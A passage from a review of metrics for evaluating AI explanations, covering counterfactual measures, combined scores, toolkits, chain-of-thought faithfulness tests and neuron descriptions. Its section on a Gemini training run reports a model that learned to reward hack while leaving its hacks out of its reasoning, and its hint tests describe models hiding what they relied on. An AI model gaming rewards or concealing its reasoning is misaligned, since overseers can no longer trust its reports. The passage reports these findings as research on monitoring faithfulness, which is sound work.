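No method was best at everything. LRP, Integrated Gradients and a related method did well on stability, faithfulness and compactness but poorly on the scrambling test. Methods based on the model's slope were about as stable and did better on the scrambling test, but they were less faithful and less compact. Some results for stability, compactness and localisation also depended on the network's design. Bommer and colleagues therefore advise scientists to decide which properties matter for their research question and compare the methods on those, rather than recommending one method for the whole field.

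### When the data change

An explanation that was accurate when given can go out of date. Suppose a recession changes which borrowers default, and the bank retrains its model. Researchers call such a change in the data "concept drift". The applicant who was told that a balance of $14,000 would be enough may now need $18,000. Stefanowski points out that existing metrics score an explanation at a single moment, so a good score does not show how long the explanation will hold. He and his colleagues have started to measure change directly. In one study, they grouped similar cases, found the change in the inputs that would give each group a different result, and compared the directions of these changes before and after a drift. A large difference suggests that the model's rules have changed. Both explanations may have been correct when given, so a metric that rewarded explanations for staying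 the same would penalise a correct update.

### What each field could settle in advance

Many of these requirements are the same for every case in a field, so experts could agree on them once and programmers could build them into a metric. Others depend on the case or the reader.

| Field | Could be settled once | Varies from case to case |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Which part of the image is the chest; that some scans matter more than others for a task | Which other diagnoses the doctor has to rule out; whether plausible heatmaps go with correct predictions at this hospital |
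| Law | That extracts should be complete passages and keep events in order | Whether these facts are enough to establish a violation |
| Credit | A limit of about four reasons; a ban on reasons that the model did not use | Whether this applicant understands the letter, and whether she wants to contest the decision or reapply |
| Climate science | A neutral value to replace missing data; a random explanation as the reference | Which physical question the scientist is asking |

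Settling such details can remove difficulties. For example, Bommer and colleagues rescaled their temperature maps so that zero meant the average temperature at each place, which gives a program a sensible value to fill in when it removes part of a map.

Seth and Sankarapu think that benchmarks for each field are a workable compromise. They acknowledge the view that universal metrics are unrealistic because medical imaging and financial auditing need different things. They propose a common core of tests for properties such as faithfulness and stability, with extra metrics for each field and a role for expert judgement. A bank and a hospital would then test faithfulness in much the same way, but only the bank would check the number of reasons in a letter.

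A benchmark for each field would be an improvement on choosing metrics separately for every paper, and MSFI shows that researchers can turn experts' habits into a formula. But it is hard to decide how broad a field should be. MSFI suits tumours that appear on several scans, but it would add nothing for a single chest X-ray, so medicine would need many benchmarks. Even a benchmark for chest X-rays might not be enough. Chapagai and colleagues used the same model and metric at each hospital and found that the relationship between plausibility and correctness changed from one hospital to another. They conclude that using heatmaps to detect errors requires labelled cases from each hospital. When they recalibrated their own detector with such cases, enrichment still did not help it identify wrong flags, although it sometimes helped with missed findings.

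Cost is another limit. Namazov and colleagues could afford to have experts analyse only ten cases, which cost thousands of euros. A benchmark would spread such costs over every method researchers later tested on it, but only while the experts' answers still applied to the models and cases in use.

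## Metrics made for one kind of explanation, and attempts to combine them

A benchmark for one field still has to specify which kind of explanation it tests, because many metrics suit only one kind. For example, a deletion curve cannot score counterfactuals, which do not rank inputs, so researchers have developed separate metrics for counterfactuals.

### Five measures of a suggested change

Let *x* be the facts in a refused application, *x′* the altered version, *f* the model's score and *t* the bank's threshold. Five measures are common. Recent methods for generating counterfactuals, such as *FlowCF* (2026) and *FCx* (2026), use versions of several of them.

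- **Validity** is the share of suggestions that would change the decision, meaning that *f(x′)* ≥ *t*.
- **Proximity** is the size of the change, Σ |*xⱼ* − *x′ⱼ*| / *sⱼ*, where *sⱼ* is the standard deviation of fact *j* among applicants.
- **Sparsity** is the number of facts for which *xⱼ* ≠ *x′ⱼ*.
- **Actionability** is the share of suggestions that leave fixed facts alone and obey rules about the others. One rule might be that nobody can gain a degree without getting older.
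- **Plausibility** is how closely the altered application resembles real ones. One version is the average distance from *x′* to its *k* nearest neighbours in the data, (1/*k*) Σ distance(*x′*, *neighbourᵢ*).

Suppose the refused applicant is 32, earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and could receive any of three suggestions. The standard deviations are $5,000 for balances, $20,000 for incomes and 10 years for ages. The plausibility figures are invented.

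| Suggestion | Valid | Proximity (lower is better) | Sparsity (lower is better) | Actionable | Plausibility (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings: have $14,000 in the account | Yes | 2.0 | 1 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Mixed: have $8,000 and earn $58,000 | Yes | 1.2 | 2 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Age: be 40 years old | Yes | 0.8 | 1 | No | 0.5 |

None of the three is best in every respect. Age is the smallest change, but she cannot make it. Mixed is the most realistic but requires two changes. Savings requires only one change, but a large one.

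The proximity column also depends on the units. In dollars, Savings is a change of $10,000 and Mixed is a change of $12,000, which reverses their order. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that all the counterfactual metrics it uses, except validity and sparsity, depend on a distance function, and that researchers usually default to a generic one. Dembinsky and colleagues mention an alternative that measures how far each fact moves in the ranking of everyone in the data. It adapts to each dataset but still counts ten percentiles of income the same as ten percentiles of savings.

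Measures of plausibility vary even more, in both calculation and scale. *CEL* (2026), a software library for counterfactuals, estimates how probable the altered case is under a statistical model of the data. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures how badly a neural network trained to reconstruct cases reconstructs the altered one.

Researchers do not agree on whether a high sparsity score is good or bad. *FlowCF* defines sparsity as the share of facts that change, so a high value is bad. In *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of the medical literature, high sparsity means that few facts change, so a high value is good.

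### Choosing from the undominated options

When no option is best on every measure, a program can still discard any option that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining options form the undominated set, also called the Pareto front.

Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, built a selection procedure on this idea:

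1. Run nine existing methods, some of them several times, to collect about 80 to 90 candidate counterfactuals for one case.
2. Discard candidates that do not change the decision or that alter a fixed fact.
3. Discard dominated candidates.
4. Combine the best value of each measure among the survivors into an "ideal point", which usually matches no real candidate. Rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 and choose the candidate nearest to that point.

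They used three measures in the last two steps. The first two were proximity and the plausibility formula above. They call the formula "feasibility", a word *FCx* uses for obeying the rules. The third was discriminative power, the share of nearby real cases that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual. Discriminative power conflicts with proximity because the smallest successful change ends just past the threshold, where many neighbours are still refusals.

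In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a 24-year-old man in census data has an income above or below $50,000. The nine methods produced 82 candidates. Five did not change the prediction, and another 18 changed his race, sex or native country, 17 of them his race. Of the 59 that remained, 13 were undominated. The final choice changed only his capital gains, from zero to $17,327. It counts as actionable because capital gains were not on the list of fixed facts, even though he may have had nothing to sell.

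In the loan example, the second step removes Age and leaves Mixed and Savings, neither of which dominates the other. When the measures are proximity, sparsity and plausibility, the ideal point combines the proximity and plausibility of Mixed with the sparsity of Savings. After rescaling, Mixed is 1 away from that point and Savings is √2 (about 1.41) away, so the program chooses Mixed. Without plausibility, the two would tie. Users don't have to set weights, but the choice of measures has the same effect, because two measures that favour the same suggestion both count towards it.

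Stępka and colleagues acknowledge that if the program calculates distance by adding up the differences on each measure, instead of using straight-line distance, choosing the candidate nearest the ideal point is the same as weighting every measure equally.

Discarding dominated candidates is the safest step because it requires no judgement about which measure matters more. Across four datasets, it removed an average of 83% of the candidates that reached it. But it can discard a suggestion that an applicant would prefer for a reason no measure covers, such as a pay rise she already expects.

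### Scoring a method on what it was built to optimise

Most methods find counterfactuals by searching for the lowest value of a formula, and the formula often contains the same measures that researchers later use to judge the result. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, for example, search for the altered case *x′* that minimises

distance(*x′*, *x*) + *λ* |*f(x′)* − 0.5| + *β* × (size of the changes) + (penalty for outliers)

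The first term represents proximity, the second moves the search towards the point where the decision flips, and the last two represent sparsity and plausibility. A low distance score therefore shows that the search worked, but gives no evidence that applicants care about distance. *Fair Recourse for All* likewise optimises validity and similarity, restricts the search to plausible cases, and then evaluates its counterfactuals on the same three properties.

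According to Stefanowski, studies that introduce a method generally show that it beats earlier ones on selected metrics. Two studies can therefore each present their own method as the best, using different metrics. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that most of these methods differ mainly in how they define "closest". Comparing them by any one definition favours the method that uses it.

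The selection procedure has the same weakness. Stępka and colleagues compared its choices with those of the nine original methods on seven measures, and it had the best average rank on all four datasets. However, it had used three of the seven to choose the winner and a fourth, actionability, as a filter. A fifth, the share of cases with any counterfactual, is easy to do well on after pooling nine methods. Only the other two measures are fairly independent of the procedure. On German credit data, the version equivalent to equal weights did best on one of these, giving the most similar advice to similar people. On the other, sparsity, it did worse than five of the nine original methods, changing about six facts on average.

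The researchers also simulated users with 136 sets of priorities. On the census data, the compromise their procedure chose was best for about 85% of these users. The simulated users cared only about the three measures the procedure had used, so the result shows that the compromise suits many weightings of those measures, but not that people would want it.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to real data, with people's ratings. In the study, 167 people rated 85 valid counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate.

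The correlations were generally weak and depended strongly on the dataset. Combining more of the metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings, so combining several imperfect metrics may not produce a good one.

With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could easily have missed moderate relationships, because it had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals came from one method, and their average ratings differed little, so the metrics had little variation to predict. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric only weakly related to people's judgements would be a poor substitute for them. Their experiment also measured opinions, and a suggestion that people dislike could still help them get a loan.

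### Why combined scores are fragile

Even if every metric were sound, someone would have to decide how to combine them. Suppose explanations A and B have these scores, where higher is better:

| | Faithfulness | Compactness | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **0.68** |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | **0.65** | 0.63 |

B scores higher than A with equal weights, but A scores higher when faithfulness gets more than 60% of the weight. An auditor could reasonably choose a weight above 60% and an applicant could choose one below it, so the same two explanations get different combined scores depending on the reader.

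An average also lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a short but mostly wrong explanation that scored 0.30 for faithfulness and 1.00 for compactness would tie with B at 0.65. A minimum score for faithfulness would prevent this, but few metrics have an agreed threshold.

Real metrics rarely share a scale, so researchers often rescale each one to run from 0 for the worst explanation in the comparison to 1 for the best:

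rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

This makes the result depend on which other explanations are in the comparison. The next table uses equal weights and adds a third explanation that is no better than A or B on either property.

| Third explanation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness 0.10, compactness 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.86** |
| Faithfulness 0.60, compactness 0.00 | **0.79** | 0.50 |

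In the second row, the added competitor is so unfaithful that it widens the faithfulness scale. This shrinks A's lead over B on faithfulness from 1 to 0.29, while B keeps its full lead on compactness. In the third row, the added competitor widens the compactness scale instead, and A wins. A researcher could therefore change the winner by adding a competitor that nobody would choose.

Discarding dominated explanations before rescaling would remove both of these added explanations, but an undominated one can have the same effect. A third explanation with scores of 0.10 and 0.75 would make B score higher than A, by 0.79 to 0.50, and one with 0.85 and 0.00 would make A score higher than B, by 0.69 to 0.50. Fixed scales would solve this problem, but researchers would first have to agree on the top and bottom of each scale.

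### Toolkits

Software toolkits collect many metrics in one place and leave users to combine them. Quantus has the widest coverage of the 17 toolkits that Le and colleagues examined, with metrics for six of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties. OpenXAI also provides synthetic data with known answers and a public leaderboard where developers can submit results.

Most of the 86 metrics in the audit evaluate explanations that show feature importance. Of the 86, 52 work on heatmaps and 51 on other lists of feature importance, and many work on both. Only two work on decision trees or rules, and two on prototypes, which explain a decision by pointing to typical examples. Eight of the 17 toolkits measure a single property. Le and colleagues say Quantus can evaluate five kinds of explanation, but three of them (feature importance, heatmaps and highlighted regions) are closely related.

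Putting a metric in a toolkit does not standardise its results either. Le and colleagues made three explanations of a model's prediction for one image of a handwritten digit. They scored each explanation for infidelity, where lower is better, using the metric's original code and three toolkits, all with default settings.

| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
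| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

All four toolkits ranked the explanations in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps differed widely. Saliency scored about 5% worse than GradientShap in Captum, but more than 200 times worse in Quantus. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to each toolkit's default way of altering the image. They advise researchers to report the toolkit's version and settings, and to compare scores only within one toolkit. Since the test used a single image, the agreement on order may not hold in general.

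A difference like this would make any combined score that used the raw numbers unreliable. If a bank averaged infidelity with compactness, switching software could change which explanation scored best, even if the metrics, the model and the explanations stayed the same.

Later software is still divided by kind of explanation. *CEL* covers only counterfactuals, and even there it needs two definitions of validity. Validity is how often the suggested changes produce the right category or, if the model outputs a number such as an interest rate, the average distance between the output and the target number.

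### One score for anything in words

The most ambitious proposal is a single number for explanations of every kind. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) defines a "degree of explainability" for any information that can be written as text. The definition starts from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining something means answering questions about it in order to produce understanding.

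Their program needs a list *A* of aspects to explain, such as "credit risk" and "loan application", and a list *Q* of basic questions, such as "why", "how" and "what". It splits the text into small statements, or details. A language model then calculates *p*, a number for how relevant each detail is to each question about each aspect. The program drops near-duplicates and details with low relevance, and calculates

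score = Σ *p*(detail, question, aspect) / (|*Q*| × |*A*|)

where the sum runs over all the remaining combinations. The more relevant details the text contains, the higher the score.

In one test, a system for credit decisions scored 0.46 when it gave only the decision and some context, and 1.52 when it also gave the output of an explanation method. In another, adding 58 web pages to the system, 50 of them from a consumer site about credit scores, raised its score from 1.19 to 18.75. People who could use the pages also did better on a quiz. A similar experiment on heart disease gave similar results, and the two experiments together had more than 190 participants.

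The evidence for the score is weaker than this suggests. In the credit experiment, five of the seven quiz questions had answers in the web pages but not in the original system. Sovrano and Vitali compared the two groups on only those five questions, so the group with the web pages was very likely to do better. They also took the list of aspects from the quiz, so the score was based on the same test whose results it was supposed to predict.

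Like Sovrano and colleagues' criteria for the AI Act, the formula does not test whether the text is true. The score also has no upper limit and no penalty for length, so a bank could raise it by attaching dozens of relevant pages to every letter. Such a letter would score poorly on most measures of compactness, and the pages would describe credit scores in general instead of the applicant's case.

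Sovrano and Vitali call the metric objective because the program always gives the same text the same score. But the score of 18.75 falls to 12.86 with a different language model, and people still have to choose the aspects. They also describe their equal weighting of all questions as naive, since earlier research suggests that people care most about "why". The metric can be used to compare different kinds of explanation, for example to check whether a heatmap with a caption, a counterfactual and a paragraph of text cover the same topics. It measures how much relevant information a text offers, but not whether that information is accurate or whether a reader can cope with it.

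A general framework made up of many separate measures can also fail to transfer to a new kind of system. In *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein tried to apply a framework for AI explanations in general to systems that recommend films, products or jobs. Many of the existing metrics were designed for models that sort cases into categories and for explanation methods added after training, so they were hard to adapt to ranked lists of recommendations or to models designed to be understandable from the start. For text explanations, researchers often use customers' reviews as the reference answer, but this works only if the system uses reviews, and people tend to write reviews about very good or very bad experiences.

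### Standardising the choice of metrics and the way researchers report them

Other researchers keep the scores as they are and try to standardise the decisions around them. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar matched criteria to uses and designed experiments, several of which Stumpf and colleagues report.

One example concerns a system that sorts images of tumours into five types and confuses two of them. A medical expert corrects its mistakes, and developers retrain it on the corrections. Explanations are judged by whether the model improves more when the expert has seen them than when the expert has not. This comparison works for heatmaps, counterfactuals and similar past cases because it scores the retrained model, not the explanation. It is close to a general measure for that one purpose, but each new kind of explanation requires another group of experts.

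Another design assesses whether a system that screens job applicants is fair. The participants expected counterfactuals to be most useful to the applicant, and feature attributions to be most useful to the hiring manager and watchdogs such as a trade union. A program could compute fidelity, stability and coverage, but measuring understanding, satisfaction and trust would require asking people in each role.

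This kind of guidance standardises which qualities to check for a given use. Software could follow it once a person had specified the use and the reader. It doesn't determine which of the many fidelity metrics to run, because the participants deliberately kept their definitions broad enough for any task or kind of explanation.

Gipiškis and Kurasova want to standardise what researchers disclose. Their evaluation card is a form with twelve fields that would accompany any paper introducing a metric. It asks for the metric's name, the property it targets and the level of evaluation, then for the models and data it suits, its assumptions, its code and the evidence for it. The remaining fields cover the risk of gaming, known failures, related metrics, what to do when metrics disagree, and other limitations. Here is how someone might fill in five of these fields for proximity, as used in the loan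 example:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Target property | How small the suggested change is |
| Assumptions | One standard deviation of savings is as hard to change as one of income |
| Gaming risk | A method can stop exactly at the threshold, so that its advice fails if the bank becomes slightly stricter |
| Known failure cases | It can favour changes that nobody can make, such as being older |
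| Disagreement handling | If the applicant plans to reapply, actionability comes before proximity |

Such a card would have exposed several of the problems in this section before anyone compared scores. The field for disagreements is particularly useful because it requires researchers to state which metric they would prioritize for a particular use. In their example card for the deletion curve, Gipiškis and Kurasova recommend preferring it to the insertion curve in safety audits meant to find the features essential to a model.

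The card has no field for whether a high score is good or bad, a point of confusion with sparsity, or for what score would be good enough. Gipiškis and Kurasova also state that the card does not resolve disagreements about which properties explanations should have, or establish whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. They suggest that language models could fill in the factual fields, such as the name and the type of data, but they leave target properties, gaming risks and known failures to the researchers because those require judgement.

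## Explanations that language models give of themselves, and descriptions of their internal parts

Language models have brought two newer kinds of written explanation into common use. A model can explain its own answer, and a program can describe what some part inside a model does. Most existing metrics don't apply to free text, so researchers have invented new tests for both kinds.

### Reasons written before or after the answer

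A language model that screens loan applications might refuse someone and then explain why, or it might write out its reasoning step by step before it decides, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates two questions about such text. The first is whether the text reflects how the model reached its decision, which applies to both kinds of text. The second is whether the decision depends on the text, which is possible only if the text comes first.

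A model's decision can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out an important cause. Suppose the applicant's file contains a note that the branch manager wants a refusal. The model writes an argument about her low savings and refuses her. Without this reasoning it might have approved her, so the decision depended on the argument. But the argument doesn't mention the note that led the model to argue for a refusal.

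### Planting a hint

The most common test for such omissions works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which it does.

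Because the researchers planted the hint, they know that a faithful explanation of the switch should mention it, but they don't learn whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, and that treats faithfulness about hints as narrower than faithfulness in general.

The result of the last step depends heavily on who or what does the reading. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 models had followed a hint, and classified each case in three ways. One program searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". A second used the same patterns and passed any case they missed to a panel of three language models, which voted. The third classifier, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason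 for the answer and not just come up in passing. The table shows the faithfulness rates for four of the models.

| Model | Patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness using the patterns and panel, but seventh using Claude. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth using the patterns and panel, and third using Claude. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, and Seed-1.6-Flash came last in both, so the test can probably identify a very unfaithful model whichever classifier a researcher picks.

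The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. The patterns and panel classified 97.3% of these cases as faithful, and Claude classified 53.9% as faithful. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, only the patterns and panel classified the explanation as faithful, and in two cases only Claude did. This is probably because a model can mention the hint without stating that it relied on it, for example by writing "the professor suggests B, but let me check" and then producing an independent-looking argument for B.

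Similar averages can also hide disagreement. For hints about how the answer would be graded, the classifiers gave different verdicts on 543 of 2,829 cases (19%), but most of the differences cancelled out, so the two rates were less than 3 percentage points apart. This disagreement would matter to someone checking a single explanation, though it might not to a company comparing two models.

Young recommends reporting the range of results from several classifiers, and does not claim that any of them is right. The dispute is partly about definitions, since a model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. A program can detect mentions quite well, but deciding whether the model presented the hint as a reason takes interpretation.

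### Editing or cutting the reasoning

Other tests change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, much as a perturbation metric changes an image. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes three such tests that Lanham and colleagues developed.

- **Early answering:** ask for the answer without the reasoning. If it is the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
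- **Adding mistakes:** put an error into one of the steps. If the model relies on its reasoning, the answer should be affected.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. The answer should stay the same.

These tests are easy to automate because a program only has to compare two answers, but the comparison is harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses a loan after reasoning that a $4,000 balance is below a $14,000 threshold, and a researcher changes the balance in that reasoning to $40,000. The model may still refuse the loan, either because it ignored its reasoning or because it reread the application and corrected the error. In the second case the model used the reasoning carefully but would still get a lower score.

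Easy questions cause a similar problem. A model that can answer immediately will give the same answer with or without its reasoning, even if that reasoning accurately describes how it got there. Deletion curves have the same fault when features are redundant.

### Checking the explanation against altered questions

If a model's explanation gives the applicant's savings as the decisive factor, researchers can change her savings and see whether the decision changes. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of this kind. A program builds an altered question from the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. The test resembles the experiments in which people predict a model's answers, but no people take part.

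*Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends the idea to every important concept in a question. For each concept, it estimates how much changing the concept affects the answer, and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the agreement between the two. If changing an applicant's first name often reversed the decision, but the explanations cited only her savings, the score would be low. This test can catch omissions that a check on the stated factors would miss, but a person or a model still has to list the concepts and write realistic variations of the question.

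A simpler version has the model write the altered question itself. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) asked language models for a small edit to a text that would change their own answer, then gave them the edited text. Qwen2.5-7B's edits changed its answer 64.8% of the time when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 35.4% of the time when it was to sort news articles by topic. The edits to the news articles also weren't small, since the number of word-level changes was about half the length of the original text.

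This test can be automated well because it is the same as the validity check for counterfactuals. But an edit that rewrites most of an article can pass the test and still explain little.

### How often the tests agree

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations from four models answering the same 310 or so commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite results on 36% to 54% of the questions, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected if each result were decided by a coin toss.

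Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because one metric was more lenient. On average, it passed 104 explanations that the other failed and failed 46 that the other passed. The difference in leniency would explain disagreement on about 19% of the questions. On nearly 30% more, the metrics disagreed about which explanations were faithful.

Scores for the quality of the writing conflict as well. Wang and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They tested one compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions about health claims. On a metric of how close explanations are to ones written by people, it scored slightly better than the original model (−4.26 against −4.41, where higher is better). On a second metric, which deducts points for errors found by a language model, its penalty was nearly three times the original's (−0.93 against −0.34).

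They also asked 48 people to rate how trustworthy and coherent some of the explanations were. The raters agreed with one another reasonably well, but a language model's ratings of the same qualities correlated only weakly or negatively with theirs, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

One reply is that these metrics need not agree, because they measure different things. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes a study of metrics for chain-of-thought reasoning, treats them as measuring separate aspects of faithfulness and recommends using them together. That is sensible for a researcher who wants a profile of a model, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe a particular explanation that passes one test and fails another.

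Disagreement also leaves open whether any of the metrics works. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* tests this with pairs of explanations of the same answer, in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. The result for each metric is its "diagnosticity":

diagnosticity = pairs in which the more faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

Random guessing would score about 0.5. The faithful explanation is identified by editing the model. If a model is edited to treat Lyon as the capital of France, an explanation that relies on Lyon is faithful to the edited model, and one that relies on Paris is not, even though Paris is the true capital. This separates faithfulness from plausibility. Like other tests with known answers, it rests on an assumption, here that the edit changed the model as intended and that the model uses the edited fact when it answers.

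### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

A metric can also stop working because developers train a model against it, and Google reported an accidental example in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run that mistakenly penalized the model's written reasoning for reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

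*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while characteristics of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

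Suppose the number of hacks grew in line with those characteristics, from 100 to 126. Then the number of hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Discussion of hacking fell far more than the number of mentioned hacks, so even the mentioned hacks may have been discussed less.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs. Google cited the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

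*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* proposes training models to pass tests like the one with altered questions. These tests compare the text with the model's behaviour, which makes them harder to pass by writing less. Google's penalty depended on the text alone, so a model could avoid it that way. A model might still learn to be consistent only on the kinds of alteration it meets in training, so researchers would need to check it with other tests held back from training.

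### Describing a neuron or a feature

Some explanations describe what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. A neuron is a single unit with an activation, a number that changes with the input. A feature is a pattern across many neurons that researchers treat as one unit. Large models have too many neurons and features for people to study one by one, so researchers use language models to write and score the descriptions.

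In scoring by simulation, one language model sees texts together with a neuron's activations and writes a short description. A second model sees only the description and a new text, and predicts the activation for each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Here is an invented example:

| | Her | bank | refused | the | loan | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
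| Actual activation | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "words about lending" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Predicted from "words for buildings" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

Scoring by detection takes less compute because the second model makes one decision per text instead of predicting a number for every word. It receives the description and a set of short texts, and picks the texts that should activate the neuron.

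With either approach, a badly chosen calculation can give a bad description a good score. Suppose a neuron is active in exactly the 100 texts about loans in a set of 10,000, and the second model applies every description perfectly. Recall (here the share of active texts that the description fits) and F1 work as they did for question answering. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive texts that the description doesn't fit. A detection test in which half the texts are active and the rest are random inactive ones also measures balanced accuracy.

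| Description | Texts it fits | Accuracy | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loans" (correct) | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Money" (too broad) | 1,000 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| "Student loans" (too narrow) | 50 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The description "money" fits ten times as many texts as it should, but it has perfect recall and loses only 0.05 in balanced accuracy. "Student loans" misses half of the texts that activate the neuron and still has an accuracy of 0.995. Because the neuron is so rarely active, even a description that fitted no text would be 99% accurate. Only F1 and correlation fall clearly both when a description is too broad and when it is too narrow.

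Researchers can check any score by making a description deliberately too broad or too narrow and seeing whether the score drops. If it doesn't, a high score is no evidence that the description is right. They can also improve a detection test by including near misses, such as texts about wages, so that a description that is too broad, such as "money", leads to visible errors.

This task suits automation better than most in explainability, if the score is well chosen, because a program can record when the neuron is active on as many texts as needed. Nobody has to decide what "important" means or replace part of an input with grey. But the score applies only to this kind of explanation, and it covers only when a neuron is active, not what it does. For example, a neuron could respond to every mention of loans without affecting the model's output.

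### Agents that explain circuits

Researchers have to intervene on a part to find out what it does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this for circuits, groups of components that together produce some behaviour.

The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components, in small models trained to carry out known programs. One program reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component detects each "x" and another combines the results. Researchers know what each component does because they can trace it back to a step in the program.

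The agent is a language model that writes and runs code. It observes a component, forms a hypothesis about what it does, and tests the hypothesis by intervening. In the example, it could swap the first component's activations for "x" with those for another letter, then check whether the output changes as if the letters had been swapped. Finally, it labels and describes each component and works out what the whole circuit does.

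Some parts of this were much easier to score automatically than others.

| Quality | How Khan and colleagues scored it |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent's code runs | A program counts the runs without errors |
| The component's role, from five labels | A program checks for an exact match |
| The description of the component | Two LLM judges compare it with the reference |
| The description of the circuit's task | Two LLM judges compare it with the reference |
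| Whether the hypothesis follows from the observations | People rate it from 0 to 2 |
| Whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis | People rate it from 0 to 2 |

An LLM judge is a language model that scores text against stated criteria. The researchers used two judges and kept the lower score, because they considered rewarding a false claim worse than undervaluing an incomplete one. On a sample of 17 components from ten circuits, the judges agreed well with people (Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for components and 0.80 for tasks). The judges had a reference description to compare with, which is much easier than deciding from scratch whether a description is true.

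The next table shows results for agents built on four language models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The last column gives the human rating of the planned experiments on the smaller sample.

| Model | Role labels | Component descriptions | Circuit's task | Code ran | Soundness of experiments (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
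| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

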